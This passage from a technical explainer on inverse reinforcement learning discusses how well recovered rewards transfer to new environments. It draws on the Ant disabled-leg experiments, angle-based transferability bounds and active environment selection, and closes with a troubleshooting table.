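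The features also explain why a single grid can't reveal overfitting. Each grid has only one goal cell. If that cell has the first distraction, "goal" and the product feature "goal with first distraction" are both 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so a model trained on that grid can put all the reward on the product and still give every cell the correct reward. On a grid whose goal lacks the first distraction, the product is 0 everywhere, and the same model gives the goal no reward.

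The true reward was linear, so the experiment measures only how much worse the results get when the model is more flexible than it needs to be. If the reward had been like the one in the "AND" task, the linear model would have failed on new grids no matter how many examples it had.

### A robot with two disabled legs

Training scores can also change little with more data. In Ant, a simulation of a four-legged robot, Zeng and colleagues tested a neural network reward that depended only on the state. They reported a score of 4,675 with one expert trajectory and 4,498 with ten, while the expert scored about 5,900. It's impossible to tell from these scores whether the nine extra trajectories made the reward more accurate.

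They also ran two transfer tests, following a set-up by Fu and colleagues in which the expert was a standard ant and the new environment had an ant with two disabled legs. In the reward transfer test, each method learned a reward from the standard ant's behaviour, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the disabled ant on that reward. In the data transfer test, each method ran directly on the disabled ant, using the standard ant's trajectories to learn from.

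| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn, which derives a reward from learned action values | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL, which trains a classifier to tell expert from learner | 130.30 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| Maximum likelihood, state-only reward | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

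Maximum likelihood did best in both tests, but training with its transferred reward achieved only 59% of the score that the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. The disabled ant could therefore have done better, but errors in the learned reward may not explain the whole shortfall, since a learned reward can also be harder to optimise.

Only the reward transfer column tests whether a recovered reward carries over to an altered robot. Zeng and colleagues used state-only rewards in these tests because they expected such rewards to depend less on the robot's dynamics. This fits the identification results, in which restricting rewards to states rules out most shaping. The transfer scores are from 2022, cover only one altered robot and have no error ranges.

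### When a good fit guarantees good transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a reward that nearly explains the behaviour in some environments leads to good behaviour in others. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, its soft-optimal policy comes within ε of the best value under the true reward.

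The rank test for two environments assumes that the observer knows both demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing it isn't enough when the observer knows the policies only approximately. Their example has two states and two actions, and the demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for being in the good state.

- In the first environment, both actions have the same effect, so the demonstrator chooses at random.
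- In the second, one action in the bad state is slightly more likely to leave the demonstrator there. The difference in probability is b.
- In the third, the demonstrator can choose whether to stay in the good state.

The first two environments pass the rank test for any b above zero. But when b is small, the negative of the true reward fits both demonstrators' choices almost perfectly. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and b = 0.01, the demonstrator in the second environment picks the better action about 50.2% of the time, and the negated reward predicts 49.8%. Separating these predictions by two standard errors takes roughly 50,000 choices in the bad state. In the third environment, by contrast, the demonstrator would stay in the good state 66% of the time, while an agent with the negated reward would stay only 36% of the time.

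The reward changes that shaping allows in one environment form a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin. The angles between two environments' subspaces show how well the pair determines the reward, which is more informative than a yes-or-no test. An approximate fit in one environment places the true reward in a thin slab around such a plane. A second environment gives a second slab, and the true reward lies where the two overlap. If the planes are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and the recovered reward can be far from the true one.

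Constant rewards belong to both subspaces, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. What matters is the next smallest, θ₂. If both demonstrators fall at most e short of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, where

ε = e / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

and η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the class of rewards. Reducing θ₂ from 90 to 10 degrees makes ε about 66 times as large.

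With a single demonstrator, the corresponding bound contains a term that grows with the largest angle between the old and the new environment. More traces don't reduce this term, so the result guarantees transfer only to similar environments.

The constants are too large for practical use. In the two-state example, ε exceeds e by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ with the usual entropy bonus, even at the best possible angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their conditions are sufficient and describe the worst case. In an experiment on a windy grid, they learned a reward from two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and tested it under a south wind and with no wind but rearranged controls. The reward transferred better when stronger winds made the first two environments less alike, which supports the general pattern.

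### Tests on a thousand new environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a transfer test for linear rewards in which an observer chooses the environments where the demonstrator performs. By default, the observer first goes through every environment in turn as a warm-up. It keeps a running total of the curvature of the loss over the environments used so far, and then picks the environment that would add the most curvature in the directions where the total is small.

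Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of traces, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for weight combinations that matter there but that no available environment can determine. Only a different set of environments can reduce this term.

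The tests used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 traces recorded in up to ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for training sets in which the environments all differed from each other by about the same amount and for sets in which some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
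|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the demonstrator's choices in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy, even though transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. The learned reward transferred better only when the traces came from several environments, and choosing those environments well helped most when some of them were redundant.

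On 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 traces as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. Villin and colleagues used small simulated environments and assumed a known β, so their results are evidence about well-specified linear models but not about human demonstrators.

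With a real demonstrator, nobody can score the agent under the true reward, but the observer can record a few traces of the demonstrator in a changed environment and compute their likelihood under the reward already recovered. This test works best in environments where the remaining candidate rewards predict different behaviour. On the six-cell grid with a wall across the dry route, a single optimal walk through the puddle would rule out every puddle weight below −9.

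### From symptoms to next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The weights keep growing during the fit | Separation: some weights make every recorded action best | Record choices between options of similar value; otherwise set the scale with a prior and report that choice |
| The profile likelihood of a weight is flat | The traces don't determine that weight | Run the rank test, then add a start, environment or discount factor that changes the result |
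| The fit is good on the training traces but poor on held-out ones | The class of rewards is too rich for the data | Use fewer features or a stronger penalty, or record more traces |
| Predicted probabilities stay wrong as traces accumulate | Wrong choice rule, discount factor or beliefs about the environment, or missing features | Change the model and compare held-out likelihoods |
| The fit is good, also on held-out traces, but transfer is poor | Shaping, wrong predictions for new combinations of features, or a planner that fails in the new environment | Check the planner on a known reward, then record traces where the remaining candidates disagree |
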